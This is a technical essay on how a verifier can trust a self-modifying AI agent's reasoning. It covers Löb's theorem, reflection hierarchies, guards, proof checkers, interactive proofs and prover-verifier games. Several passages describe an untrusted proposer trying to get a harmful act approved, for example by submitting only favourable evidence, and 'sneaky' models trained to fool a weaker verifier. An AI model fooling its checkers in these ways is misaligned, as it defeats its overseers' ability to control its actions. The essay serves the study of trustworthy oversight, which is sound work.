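"Proves more" needs a sharper definition too. Logicians usually compare theories by *consistency strength*. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) defines U as at least as strong as T if a suitable base theory proves that Con(U) implies Con(T). U is strictly stronger if the base theory does not also prove the converse. A theory can prove more theorems than another without being stronger in this sense. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves everything that PA proves, plus the falsehood ¬Con(PA), but the two have the same consistency strength because each is consistent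 if the other is. Some pairs of theories are not comparable, but the theories that mathematicians use, from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, fall into a single order of strength, and nobody has a good explanation of why.

### A hierarchy of theories

Take a theory T and add the soundness schema for T as new axioms. Call the result T+1. For this purpose the schema has to be slightly more general than the list of sentences □P → P. It has an axiom for each formula P(x):

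For every x, if T proves P(x), then P(x).

Logicians call this *uniform reflection*, and they call the list with one entry per sentence *local reflection*. *Reflection principles and provability algebras in formal arithmetic* (Beklemishev, 2005) is the standard survey of both. The guarantee the company wanted for its approval program A, "for every x, if A approves x, then Safe(x)", has the uniform form. T+1 proves it immediately, since A approves x only if T proves Safe(x). Similarly, a parent that uses T+1 can carry out step 3 of the argument for an offspring that uses T, and the remaining steps then follow.

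T+1 also solves one of Weaver's puzzles. His machine M had proved that every instance P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on has a T-proof, but it could not conclude that P holds for every number, which it can do in T+1. According to *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019), a rule that permits this inference adds exactly as much to T as uniform reflection does. So M needs to move from T to T+1, and the same puzzle then arises for proofs in T+1.

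If T+1 is consistent, it does not prove its own soundness schema, by Löb's theorem. T+2 adds the schema for T+1, T+3 adds the schema for T+2, and the levels continue through the ordinals. Ordinals extend counting past the natural numbers, which are followed by ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. T+ω has the axioms of every T+n, and T+(ω+1) adds the schema for T+ω. The hierarchy runs through the *computable* ordinals, those for which a program can decide which of two positions comes first, because a machine must be able to recognise the axioms.

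A parent that uses T+3 can approve an offspring that uses T+2, which can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. The last agent can still build a simple device such as a thermostat, but it cannot approve a successor on the ground that the successor reasons soundly in T. An agent at level ω can give its offspring T+n for any finite n, but if it chooses a billion, the offspring can have at most a billion further generations. Starting at a higher ordinal postpones such choices but does not avoid them, because the levels descend from parent to offspring and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

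A limit of this kind is a problem even if the designers start at a level whose number has a hundred digits, which no real line of successors would ever use up. Tiling requires an agent to approve its own design, and an agent at level n can't approve staying at level n, so it would have to weaken itself every time it considered whether to keep its design.

The finite limit also depends on the choice of hierarchy. Walsh notes that there are infinite sequences of consistent theories, each strictly weaker in consistency strength than the one before. All known examples rely on self-reference or other devices that logicians invented for the purpose.

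### What the offspring can no longer prove

T+1 always proves Con(T), so each generation loses at least that theorem. The generation that drops from PA+1 to PA, at the bottom of the hierarchy, also loses a theorem unrelated to logic.

In 1944 Reuben Goodstein described a way to generate sequences of numbers. Write a number in base 2, exponents included. Replace every 2 that serves as a base with a 3, and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3, again including the exponents, replace the 3s with 4s, subtract 1, and continue in this way until the sequence reaches 0. The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the one starting from 4 begins as follows.

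| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers grow for an extremely long time, but this sequence reaches 0 after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. The ordinals in the last column show why. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every Goodstein sequence ends.

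For any particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence ends, if necessary by listing all the steps. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove the general statement that the sequence ends for *every* starting number. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) describes a later proof that compares rates of growth. If PA proved the general statement, it would prove that the function "number of steps until the sequence from m reaches 0" has a value for every m. PA can prove this only for functions that grow more slowly.

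PA does prove that each instance has a PA-proof. So PA+1 proves the general statement, by uniform reflection.

A hypothetical flood barrier has an absurdly long delay. After an alarm, it runs a Goodstein sequence from whatever number the operator has typed in, and it closes the inlets when the sequence reaches 0. The goal is for the inlets to close eventually after every alarm. A parent that uses PA+1 can prove that the barrier achieves this goal. Its offspring, which uses PA, cannot prove this, so it would refuse to build a barrier that its parent would have accepted. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also use Goodstein sequences to illustrate this loss of strength.

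It is easy to find a strong enough verifier for an agent that reasons in PA, because ZFC proves that every theorem of PA is true. In ZFC, one can treat the natural numbers as a set, define truth in that set for sentences of arithmetic, and show that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. The richer language of set theory allows this definition, which Tarski's theorem rules out in the language of arithmetic. Anyone who checks a PA-based agent with ordinary mathematics is therefore using a theory much stronger than PA+1, and the Löbian obstacle does not arise. Some developers of proof assistants do something similar when they assume an extra axiom to verify their own checker.

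### The least strength that suffices

A verifier needs extra strength only if it relies on the agent's reasoning. How much it then needs depends on what "safe" means, and may be much less than ZFC, or even than T+1.

Suppose Safe(x) has the form "at every step n, a condition holds", where a program can check the condition for any given x and n. The claim that a program never writes outside its directory has this form. Adding Con(T) to T is then enough, because if T proved a false claim of this form, it would also prove that the condition fails at some step, and so would be inconsistent.

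But the verifier doesn't need T's other axioms. The argument only requires that T can reproduce any finite computation and that, if T proves a claim about every step, it also proves the claim for each single step. PA proves both facts about T. So PA + Con(T) proves a single sentence stating that, for all x, if T proves Safe(x), then Safe(x) is true. The company gets its guarantee by combining that sentence with an inspection of A's code.

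To trust T's claims that a condition holds at every step, the verifier must be able to prove at least Con(T). The sentence 0 = 1 can count as such a claim, with a condition that ignores the step. A verifier that proves all of T's claims of this form to be true therefore proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is Con(T). So trust in T's "at every step" claims is equivalent to Con(T). Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, note that a theory far weaker than PA proves a version of this equivalence. The functions that this theory proves to have a value for every input are exactly those computable in polynomial time.

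A verifier that proves only a little more than T may still be too weak. Walsh describes a "slow" consistency statement for PA, due to Sy Friedman, Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann. Con(PA) amounts to the claim that all the fragments of PA, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, are consistent. The slow version makes this claim only for the numbers at which a certain very fast-growing function has a value. The function has a value at every number, but PA cannot prove this. PA plus the slow statement proves more than PA but does not prove Con(PA), so it cannot certify PA's safety proofs.

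The verifier can still be unable to prove most of what the agent proves. Suppose T is ZFC and ZFC is consistent. PA + Con(ZFC) contains no theory of infinite sets, and it does not even prove that all Goodstein sequences end, which ZFC proves easily. Con(ZFC) is the statement that no number codes a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1. If PA with this axiom proved that every Goodstein sequence ends, then PA alone would prove that, for every m, a search finds a number y such that either the sequence from m reaches 0 at step y or y codes a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1. Since no y codes such a proof, the search takes as long as the Goodstein sequence does, and PA cannot prove that any search this long always succeeds.

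A verifier that uses PA + Con(ZFC) can certify that a ZFC-based agent is right whenever the agent proves that a program never does X, although the verifier could not have found many of these proofs itself. The verifier's theory must have greater consistency strength than the agent's. PA + Con(ZFC) meets this requirement because it proves Con(ZFC), even though ZFC proves many things that PA + Con(ZFC) does not.

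We can measure the size of this step by counting how many consistency statements we must add to EA⁺, a weak theory of arithmetic, to obtain all the "at every step" claims that a given theory proves. The count may run through the infinite ordinals. For PA, according to Walsh, it is ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. For PA + Con(PA), it is ε₀·2. Adding Con(PA) doubles the count because PA, with its induction axioms, can prove much more from Con(PA) than EA⁺ can.

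Con(T) is enough only if T can confirm any counterexample. More generally, a lemma in *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) states that soundness for a class of claims reduces to consistency if the class includes a contradiction and the theory proves that it can refute every false claim in the class. A program running on its own meets this condition. A reservoir may not, because T cannot calculate next month's rain, so an overflow could happen that T cannot prove. The designers can get round this by putting the rain into the claim: "for every finite sequence of daily rainfalls within these limits, the controller keeps the water below the rim". A counterexample is then a specific list of numbers, which T can check. Con(T) cannot establish that the real weather will stay within the limits or that the pumps work as described.

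To trust T's proofs that something *eventually* happens, the verifier needs more than T's consistency, because a consistent theory can prove false claims of this kind, as the example of PA + ¬Con(PA) showed. It needs T to be *1-consistent*, which means that T never proves that a search succeeds while also proving, for each number separately, that the search does not succeed at that number. Cheng (2024) explains in *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* that PA proves its own 1-consistency is equivalent to its soundness for claims that a search succeeds. PA also proves that its 1-consistency is equivalent to the statement that all Goodstein sequences end. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) states a general equivalence that extends this soundness to claims that a search succeeds for every input, such as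 "after every alarm, the inlets eventually close". A verifier based on PA can therefore trust all of PA's proofs of this kind if and only if it accepts that all Goodstein sequences end.

More complicated claims, such as "from some point on, the program makes no more errors", require still stronger kinds of consistency. But engineers rarely need claims that something will happen eventually, with no time limit. "The inlets close within ten minutes of every alarm" is a claim about every step, so Con(T) is enough for it.

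### The theory at the top

A stronger theory can prove PA + Con(T) consistent, but this gives us a reason to trust PA + Con(T) only if we already trust the stronger theory. At some point people accept a theory without such a proof.

A proof of Con(T) in T+1 would do little to reassure someone with real doubts about T. T+1 contains all of T's axioms, so any contradiction in T is also a contradiction in T+1. A proof of Con(T) in T itself would reassure them even less, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

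In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treats this as part of a wider problem. He counts anything that checks proofs or software as a verifier, including single mathematicians, the mathematical community and computer programs. Any of them can make mistakes, so each needs another verifier to check it. The chain usually ends with a human, whose workings nobody can verify. A verifier that checked itself would not end the regress, because a fault could make it report that it was correct. For the end of the chain, his classification includes an "axiomatically correct" verifier, which people accept without justification. He concludes that more checking can make an error less and less likely but can never give certainty.

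This is reasonable for bugs and hardware faults, which independent checks do reduce. But the regress of theories would remain even if every checker worked perfectly, because checking a proof in T with more checkers for T gives no further evidence that T's axioms are true.

In 1939 Alan Turing proposed using the regress as a method. Someone who accepts T has a principled reason to accept Con(T), then the consistency of the enlarged theory, and so on into the infinite ordinals. Turing proved that every true claim of the "at every step" kind has a proof at level ω+1 of some such sequence that starts from PA. This would seem to let a verifier certify every safe program.

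The problem is in the words "some such sequence". Adding a consistency statement for a theory requires describing the theory's axioms in arithmetic, and at infinite levels there are many ways to do so. A simplified version of Turing's trick starts with a program c that is in fact safe and describes a list of axioms as "the axioms of PA, and also 0 = 1 if c ever writes outside its directory". Since c is safe, the list contains exactly PA's axioms. But the statement that the list, so described, is consistent immediately implies that c is safe. Nobody can tell that this is a description of PA without already knowing that c is safe. Walsh reports that Turing himself called the theorem "of no value". A verifier that adopts consistency statements must therefore prove that each description fits the intended theory. Otherwise anyone could use such a description to add an arbitrary safety claim.

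In 1962 Solomon Feferman refuted Turing's further conjecture that repeatedly adding local reflection would yield every true sentence of arithmetic. The Goodstein example shows why the conjecture fails. The axiom □P → P adds nothing to a theory that already proves P, and otherwise it follows from the true sentence ¬□P, which states that no number codes a proof of P. ¬□P is an "at every step" claim, and adding true claims of that kind to PA never yields the theorem that all Goodstein sequences end, by the same argument as for Con(ZFC).

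Feferman showed that with uniform reflection in place of local reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof at some level. In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) give new proofs and calculate how high a level is needed. For true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", an ordering of length ω+1 is enough. But Feferman's proof again depends on descriptions with the answers built in. Some routes up the hierarchy yield all the truths of arithmetic, but Walsh points out that identifying such a route is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

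Feferman also held that accepting a theory implicitly commits a person to more than the theory proves. Łełyk and Nicolai review an argument that these commitments include uniform reflection. For any particular numbers t and n, T proves "if t codes a proof of P(n), then P(n)". Adding all these sentences to T's axioms produces no new theorems, so it should produce no new commitments. But someone who accepts a theory and can easily see that every instance of a statement is among its axioms should also accept the general statement, which here is uniform reflection for P.

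The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which turns acceptance of the instances into acceptance of the generalization. This assumption is plausible for a person, but a machine that acts only on T-proofs will not accept the generalization unless its designers add the new axioms. They could also program it to add them automatically, level after level. The statements it would ever accept would then again be the theorems of a single theory with mechanically recognisable axioms. If that theory is consistent, it does not prove its own soundness schema.

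## When can a weaker verifier certify a stronger system?

A verifier needs a stronger theory than the agent's when it infers "x is safe" from "the agent has proved that x is safe". If it can establish safety another way, it may be able to certify an agent that is far more intelligent and reasons in a far stronger theory.

Suppose an agent controls a pump by sending it whole numbers, and any number above 100 would burst a pipe. The designers put a guard between the agent and the pump, which repeats three steps:

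1. Wait for the agent to produce a number y.
2. If y is at most 100, send y to the pump.
3. Otherwise, send nothing.

PA proves that the pump never receives a number above 100, because only step 2 sends anything, and only after the comparison has succeeded. The proof does not depend on how the agent arrives at y, so the agent may reason in PA, in ZFC or in an inconsistent theory that proves 500 is less than 100. The guard makes the comparison itself, so that proof has no effect on the result.

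The approval program A had to rely on T's proofs because Safe(x) is a claim about infinitely many steps. The guard only has to enforce a rule that a short computation can check before each output. It could also enforce more complicated rules. For example, if it stored the last number it sent, it could block sudden jumps that might damage the pump.

The proof assumes that the agent can reach the pump only through the guard. If the agent could overwrite the guard's memory or reach the pump through another wire, the bound would no longer hold. The verifier therefore also has to prove that the hardware and operating system prevent both, but it still doesn't have to prove anything about the agent's reasoning.

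Verifiers also don't have to reach a verdict on every program. Engineers use program analysers that can return "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". Such a tool may return "unsure" for many safe programs, but an agent that gets this result for a change to its own code can submit a version that is easier to analyse. A weak verifier can therefore certify a powerful system if somebody has built it to be easy to check.

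### An untrusted proposer and a trusted checker

When safety depends on an act's distant consequences, comparing numbers is not enough. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider dividing an agent for such cases into an untrusted proposer and a trusted proof checker, much like the suggester and checker in Fallenstein and Soares's design. The proof must show that the proposed act achieves the goal G.

The checker is a guard that allows an act only if a valid T-proof accompanies it. A parent can prove from the checker's code that the agent follows this rule, without proving anything about the proposer. The proposer could be a neural network that nobody understands, or could be looking for a way to get a harmful act approved, because the checker rejects an invalid proof regardless of what produced it. Nearly all of the agent's intelligence can be in the proposer, and the designers can replace the proposer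 with a better one without verifying the agent again.

When an agent is divided into a proposer and a checker, only the checker's theory, T, matters to the parent. The proposer can use ZFC, a stronger theory or guesswork to find its proofs, as long as it writes them in T. So if G is an "at every step" claim, a parent that uses PA + Con(T) can approve the agent, however strong the proposer's theory is. A parent that uses T still faces the Löbian obstacle.

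A weaker T rules out more acts, because the agent cannot perform any act whose justification requires more than T. With PA as T, for example, it could not build the flood barrier that waits for a Goodstein sequence to end. Some proofs also become impractically long. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that a stronger theory can have enormously shorter proofs of theorems that the weaker theory also proves.

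Yudkowsky and Herreshoff warn that the division of work between proposer and checker fails for probabilistic reasoning. A valid proof remains valid when premises are added, so the checker does not have to ask what the proposer left out. But one further fact can overturn a probable conclusion. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 valves of a certain type have stuck. Based on type alone, a valve has a 1% chance of sticking. If it also belongs to a batch of ten, nine of which stuck, the chance is 90%. Both calculations are correct, and a proposer trying to get the valve approved could submit only the first.

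To catch this, the checker would have to determine whether the proposer had left out anything relevant, which could take as much intelligence as the proposer has. The designers could instead require a proof about the probability given all the records in a fixed file. The proposer could then no longer choose the evidence, but the exact calculation is usually infeasible for a large file. An approximation requires deciding which records to ignore, and if the proposer makes that decision, it can again leave out relevant evidence.

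### Finding a proof and checking one

A *certificate* is a proof or other evidence that comes with a claim and that a verifier can check. Certificates are useful because checking one is often much easier than finding one. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by giving its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The search reportedly took Cole three years of Sundays, but anyone can check the answer with one long multiplication. PA proves that a number is not prime if it is the product of two smaller numbers, so someone who checks the factors does not need to know how Cole found them.

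George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applies the idea to programs from strangers. Suppose a stranger offers a network traffic filter that has to run in the core of an operating system, where a stray write to memory could crash the machine. The procedure has four steps.

1. The host publishes a safety policy, for instance that a filter may read only the incoming packet and write only to its own scratch memory.
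2. The filter's author sends the code together with a proof.
3. The host computes a formula from the code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
4. The host checks that the proof establishes exactly this formula, and then runs the filter without any further checks.

The author does the hard work of finding the proof. Step 3 prevents the author from submitting a valid proof about a different, harmless program. If somebody alters the code in transit, the formula normally changes and the proof fails. If the proof still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy.

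The host accepts one specific proof at a time, so it needs no soundness schema. Its designers may also want a guarantee that *every* filter it will ever accept is safe. They would then have to show that the rules of proof are sound, but ordinary mathematics is enough for this because the rules concern little more than arithmetic and memory addresses.

In November 2026, AI systems wrote proofs of a famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, and much simpler programs could check them. The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both quantities combine products, one for every way of choosing an entry from each row without using a column twice. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and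 subtracts the rest. A 10 × 10 table already has 3,628,800 products, but there are shortcuts for computing the determinant, and the number of additions and multiplications they require grows only polynomially with the size of the table. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that for an n × n table the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0, which eventually exceeds every polynomial. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, calls this the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

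Both proofs came with Lean versions. Anthropic's Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. An internal Claude research model found the result and wrote both the paper and the formal proof. Lean had checked the proof before any human mathematician did. Aaronson thinks such a check establishes correctness to a much higher standard than journals normally require.

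Lean's checker could not have found either proof. It cannot identify promising lemmas and only tests whether its rules allow each step. The result does not depend on the mathematical ability or honesty of the model that wrote the proof. Nobody had to show beforehand that everything Claude proves is true, because the checker tested each of these proofs directly.

The checker can be a small program and still need a large computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's machine ran out of memory. The check succeeded on a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic let the blogger use temporarily.

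### Questions instead of a written proof

For some claims, the shortest known written proof is far too long for a fast verifier to read. An *interactive proof* replaces it with a conversation in which the verifier asks random questions. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues developed the idea in the 1980s.

Suppose a verifier has two networks, each a set of numbered points with lines between some of them. A prover claims that no renumbering of the points turns one network into the other. Checking every renumbering would take the verifier far too long. It secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, renumbers its points at random and sends the result to the prover, which has to name the original. If the claim is true, a sufficiently powerful prover always answers correctly. If it is false, the renumbered copy contains no information about the coin toss, so even a prover of unlimited power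 has only a 50% chance of being right. Its chance of answering correctly 40 times in a row is less than one in a trillion.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, give the general definition. The verifier must be fast, which means that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the question, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. The definition has two conditions:

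- *Completeness*: some honest prover convinces the verifier of every true claim.
- *Soundness*: if a claim is false, no prover convinces the verifier with probability greater than s.

The number s is the *soundness error*. In the example it is ½ for one round and (½)⁴⁰ for forty. This differs from the soundness of a theory because it describes the verifier's tests and assumes nothing about the prover's axioms. For a given question there are only finitely many possible conversations, so the bound on the error is a fact about counting, and PA can prove it for all provers at once, including those that reason in an inconsistent theory. The verifier still relies on its coin tosses being random and, in this example, hidden from the prover.

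Interactive proofs exist for exactly those yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, writes this as IP = PSPACE. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. These proofs turn a claim about exponentially many cases into claims about polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if d is small and the verifier chooses from millions of points, a random test will almost certainly expose a false claim.

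The theorem also covers the question of whether T has a proof of 0 = 1 with at most k symbols. A program can check each candidate in turn, reusing the same memory, though this takes exponentially long. So a powerful enough prover could convince a fast verifier that T has no such proof. The theorem does not cover Con(T), which is a claim about proofs of every length.

The verifier need not understand why a claim is true. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), an earlier essay by Aaronson, describes someone with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis who wants to keep it secret. Sceptical experts receive an encrypted copy and ask to see a few randomly chosen pieces. By repeating this with fresh encryptions, they can become practically certain that the proof exists while learning nothing about it except a limit on its length.

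### Training a model to convince a weaker verifier

The theorem guarantees that a suitable prover exists, but someone still has to build it. Amit and colleagues study how to train one. Their *Self-Proving model* gives an answer and then replies to a verifier's questions. The verifier is an ordinary hand-written program whose soundness error a human has proved to be small.

Suppose a model convinces the verifier with probability β on inputs drawn from a fixed source. Its answers to those inputs are then correct with probability at least β − s, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. The probability β is an average over inputs, but the limit s applies to every input. That limit is more useful than a high average score to someone with one important question. If the verifier rejects the answer, the user knows not to rely on it.

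The paper analyses two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the model learns to imitate recorded conversations in which the verifier accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model generates its own conversations and training reinforces the successful ones. According to Amit and colleagues, the now widespread practice of training language models with automatically checkable rewards implements the second method.

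As a test, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. This problem has a short certificate. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, it is enough to show that 21 divides both numbers and that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. The equation implies that every common divisor also divides 21, so none is larger. The best version of the model convinced the verifier on 96% of inputs, according to Papernotes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a summary of the paper. This is a toy problem, because a greatest common divisor is easy to compute without a model.

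For most questions people ask language models, nobody knows how to write such a verifier. *Prover-verifier games* train the verifier as well. One model learns to write convincing correct solutions, a "sneaky" one learns to write convincing wrong solutions, and a weaker model learns to tell them apart. In an earlier experiment by Kirchner and colleagues (2024), a model trained this way solved about 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They called this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

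Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid this problem by separating the two jobs. They first train a solver only to get the right answer. A translator model then rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A "sneaky" translator receives the correct answer and has to argue for a different one. The solver and translators are 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and the verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. Kim and Lee trained them on 16,000 school mathematics problems.

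On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while a model trained with the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. In the second round of training, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee caution that the model trained with the ordinary game may have scored lower partly because they did not let it reason before writing its proof.

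They also prove that if the game reaches a certain equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts no wrong solution. But training only approximates such an equilibrium, so the trained verifier, unlike the handwritten one, has no proven limit on its errors. Training the verifier also requires problems with known answers, which are lacking where a strong model would be most useful.

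It is also uncertain how well these methods would work with human verifiers. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues did find this effect for people working under time pressure. It also notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, which a tired human may not manage.

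### What a certificate leaves out

A valid certificate establishes only the statement it proves. If numbers between 50 and 100 overheat the pump, the guard will still let them through. Similarly, a program proven never to write outside its directory could still send the directory's contents to a stranger.

Even a precise mathematical claim can be mistranslated into a formal language. Xena gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because no proof of the statement will pass the checker. A formal statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof.

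In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code, by Xena's count. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily think Lean had checked the main theorem.

Reading the formal statement may itself be a lot of work. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry when the post appeared, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. Mathematicians agree on what the Hodge conjecture means, but nobody has a definition of "the assistant does not manipulate its users" that a checker could use. Proposals for AI systems with formal safety guarantees also have to deal with this problem.

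Many acts also come without a certificate, and the verifier then cannot distinguish a dangerous act from a safe one whose proof nobody has found. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. Some of the conjectures it failed to prove may well be true.

The verifier could block both, but then it needs a safe default. Sending nothing to the pump is harmless on most days, but during a flood it may cause the reservoir to overflow. The designers would have to prove that the default is safe whenever the agent might fail to find a proof in time.

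If the verifier allows acts without a certificate, it loses its guarantee for those acts and again has to judge how far it can trust the agent's reasoning. For example, three of the papers that OpenAI released without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

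## Can a different logic or rule of action remove the obstacle?

In the parent-offspring model, an agent performs an act only if it has a proof in T that the act achieves its goal G. Designers could change this rule so that the agent may act on something weaker than a proof of G, or they could change T. Some changes of both kinds let an agent approve successors without limit, but they often have serious drawbacks, which depend on G.

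### Acting on a proof that a proof exists

Weaver's machine M could escape two of its puzzles by acting on a proof of □P as well as on a proof of P. A parent can use the same idea. Suppose its offspring, A₀, performs an act b only when T proves b → G. If A₀ performs b, T can prove that it does, because a proof can reproduce the run, so T also proves G. By formalizing this argument, the parent gets a T-proof that building A₀ leads to □G. It still has no proof of G, but if its own rule requires only □G, it may build A₀.

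More generally, suppose an agent of level n performs an act only if it has a proof in T that the act leads to □ⁿG, where □ⁿ is n boxes in a row. An agent of level n + 1 can then build one of level n. Every level uses the same theory, so no generation loses theorems. Anyone who believes that T is sound can accept agents of every level. For instance, if □□G is true, then T proves □G, so by soundness □G is true. This means that T proves G, so by soundness G is true.

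However, to build another agent of its own level, an agent of level n would have to derive □ⁿG from □ⁿ⁺¹G. By Löb's theorem, T proves □ⁿ⁺¹G → □ⁿG only if it proves □ⁿG outright. Each new agent must therefore have a lower level than the agent that built it. An agent of level 100 can have a hundred generations of descendants, and the last generation cannot delegate in this way.

A rule that allows any number of boxes does not help either. The parent could then prove that its offspring's act leads to □ⁿG for *some* n. But its own rule requires a proof for a particular n, and it cannot tell which.

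### A chain of theories with no last member

Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be an infinite sequence of theories in which each Tₙ consists of PA and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. The first agent uses T₀, its offspring uses T₁, and so on, and each agent can carry out step 3 of the parent's argument for the next one. Stiennon reports in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* that exactly one sequence satisfies this definition, although the definition looks circular because each theory refers to a later one and there is no last theory to start from.

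Unfortunately, all the theories in this sequence are inconsistent. Let X be the sentence "at least one theory in the chain is consistent".

1. Reason in PA + X. By X, some Tₙ is consistent.
2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because this follows from one instance of the soundness schema. So Tₙ proves X.
3. Tₙ also contains PA, so it proves everything that PA + X proves. Since Tₙ is consistent, PA + X is consistent too.
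4. PA + X has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves X false.

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the general result behind this. No program can list a chain of consistent theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … containing PA if PA proves, for all n at once, that Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ consistent. There are computable chains of sound theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent, but PA cannot prove this about the whole chain.

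Marcello Herreshoff's repair uses this loophole. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1". Each Tₙ now consists of PA and the axiom "if ψ(n), then φ" for every instance φ of the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. If ZFC is consistent, Tₙ can prove ψ(n) by checking the number n, and can then derive every instance of the schema. But PA cannot prove ∀n ψ(n), since that would amount to proving Con(ZFC), so step 2 fails.

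Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent and that n codes its first contradiction. Then the condition in Tₙ fails, so Tₙ adds nothing to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is PA with the soundness schema for PA, Tₙ₋₂ is PA with the schema for Tₙ₋₁, and so on down to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove this, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which would make ZFC inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is, and the later theories are too, because a contradiction in one of them would produce a contradiction in the one before. Łełyk and Walsh describe a very similar chain by the logician Albert Visser.

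Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe the repaired chain as reflectively coherent, meaning that a theory that proves "for every x, P(x) is provable" also proves "for every x, P(x)". Weaver's proof rules this out for each individual theory, since each is consistent, contains PA and has axioms that a program can list. A version that drops one level does hold. If T₀ proves "for every x, T₁ proves P(x)", then T₀ proves "for every x, P(x)". This is enough for a parent that relies on its offspring's proofs, but it doesn't solve M's puzzle, which was about proofs in M's own theory.

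### The button that nobody presses

Herreshoff's theories are consistent, but they prove something false. An example from Fallenstein and Soares shows why. An agent's goal is that somebody presses a certain button, at any time. At each step the agent can either press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, with the same source code. It reasons, "If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have found a proof that it will get pressed anyway. Either way it gets pressed, so I may as well wait." The same reasoning works at every later step, so the agent waits forever. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

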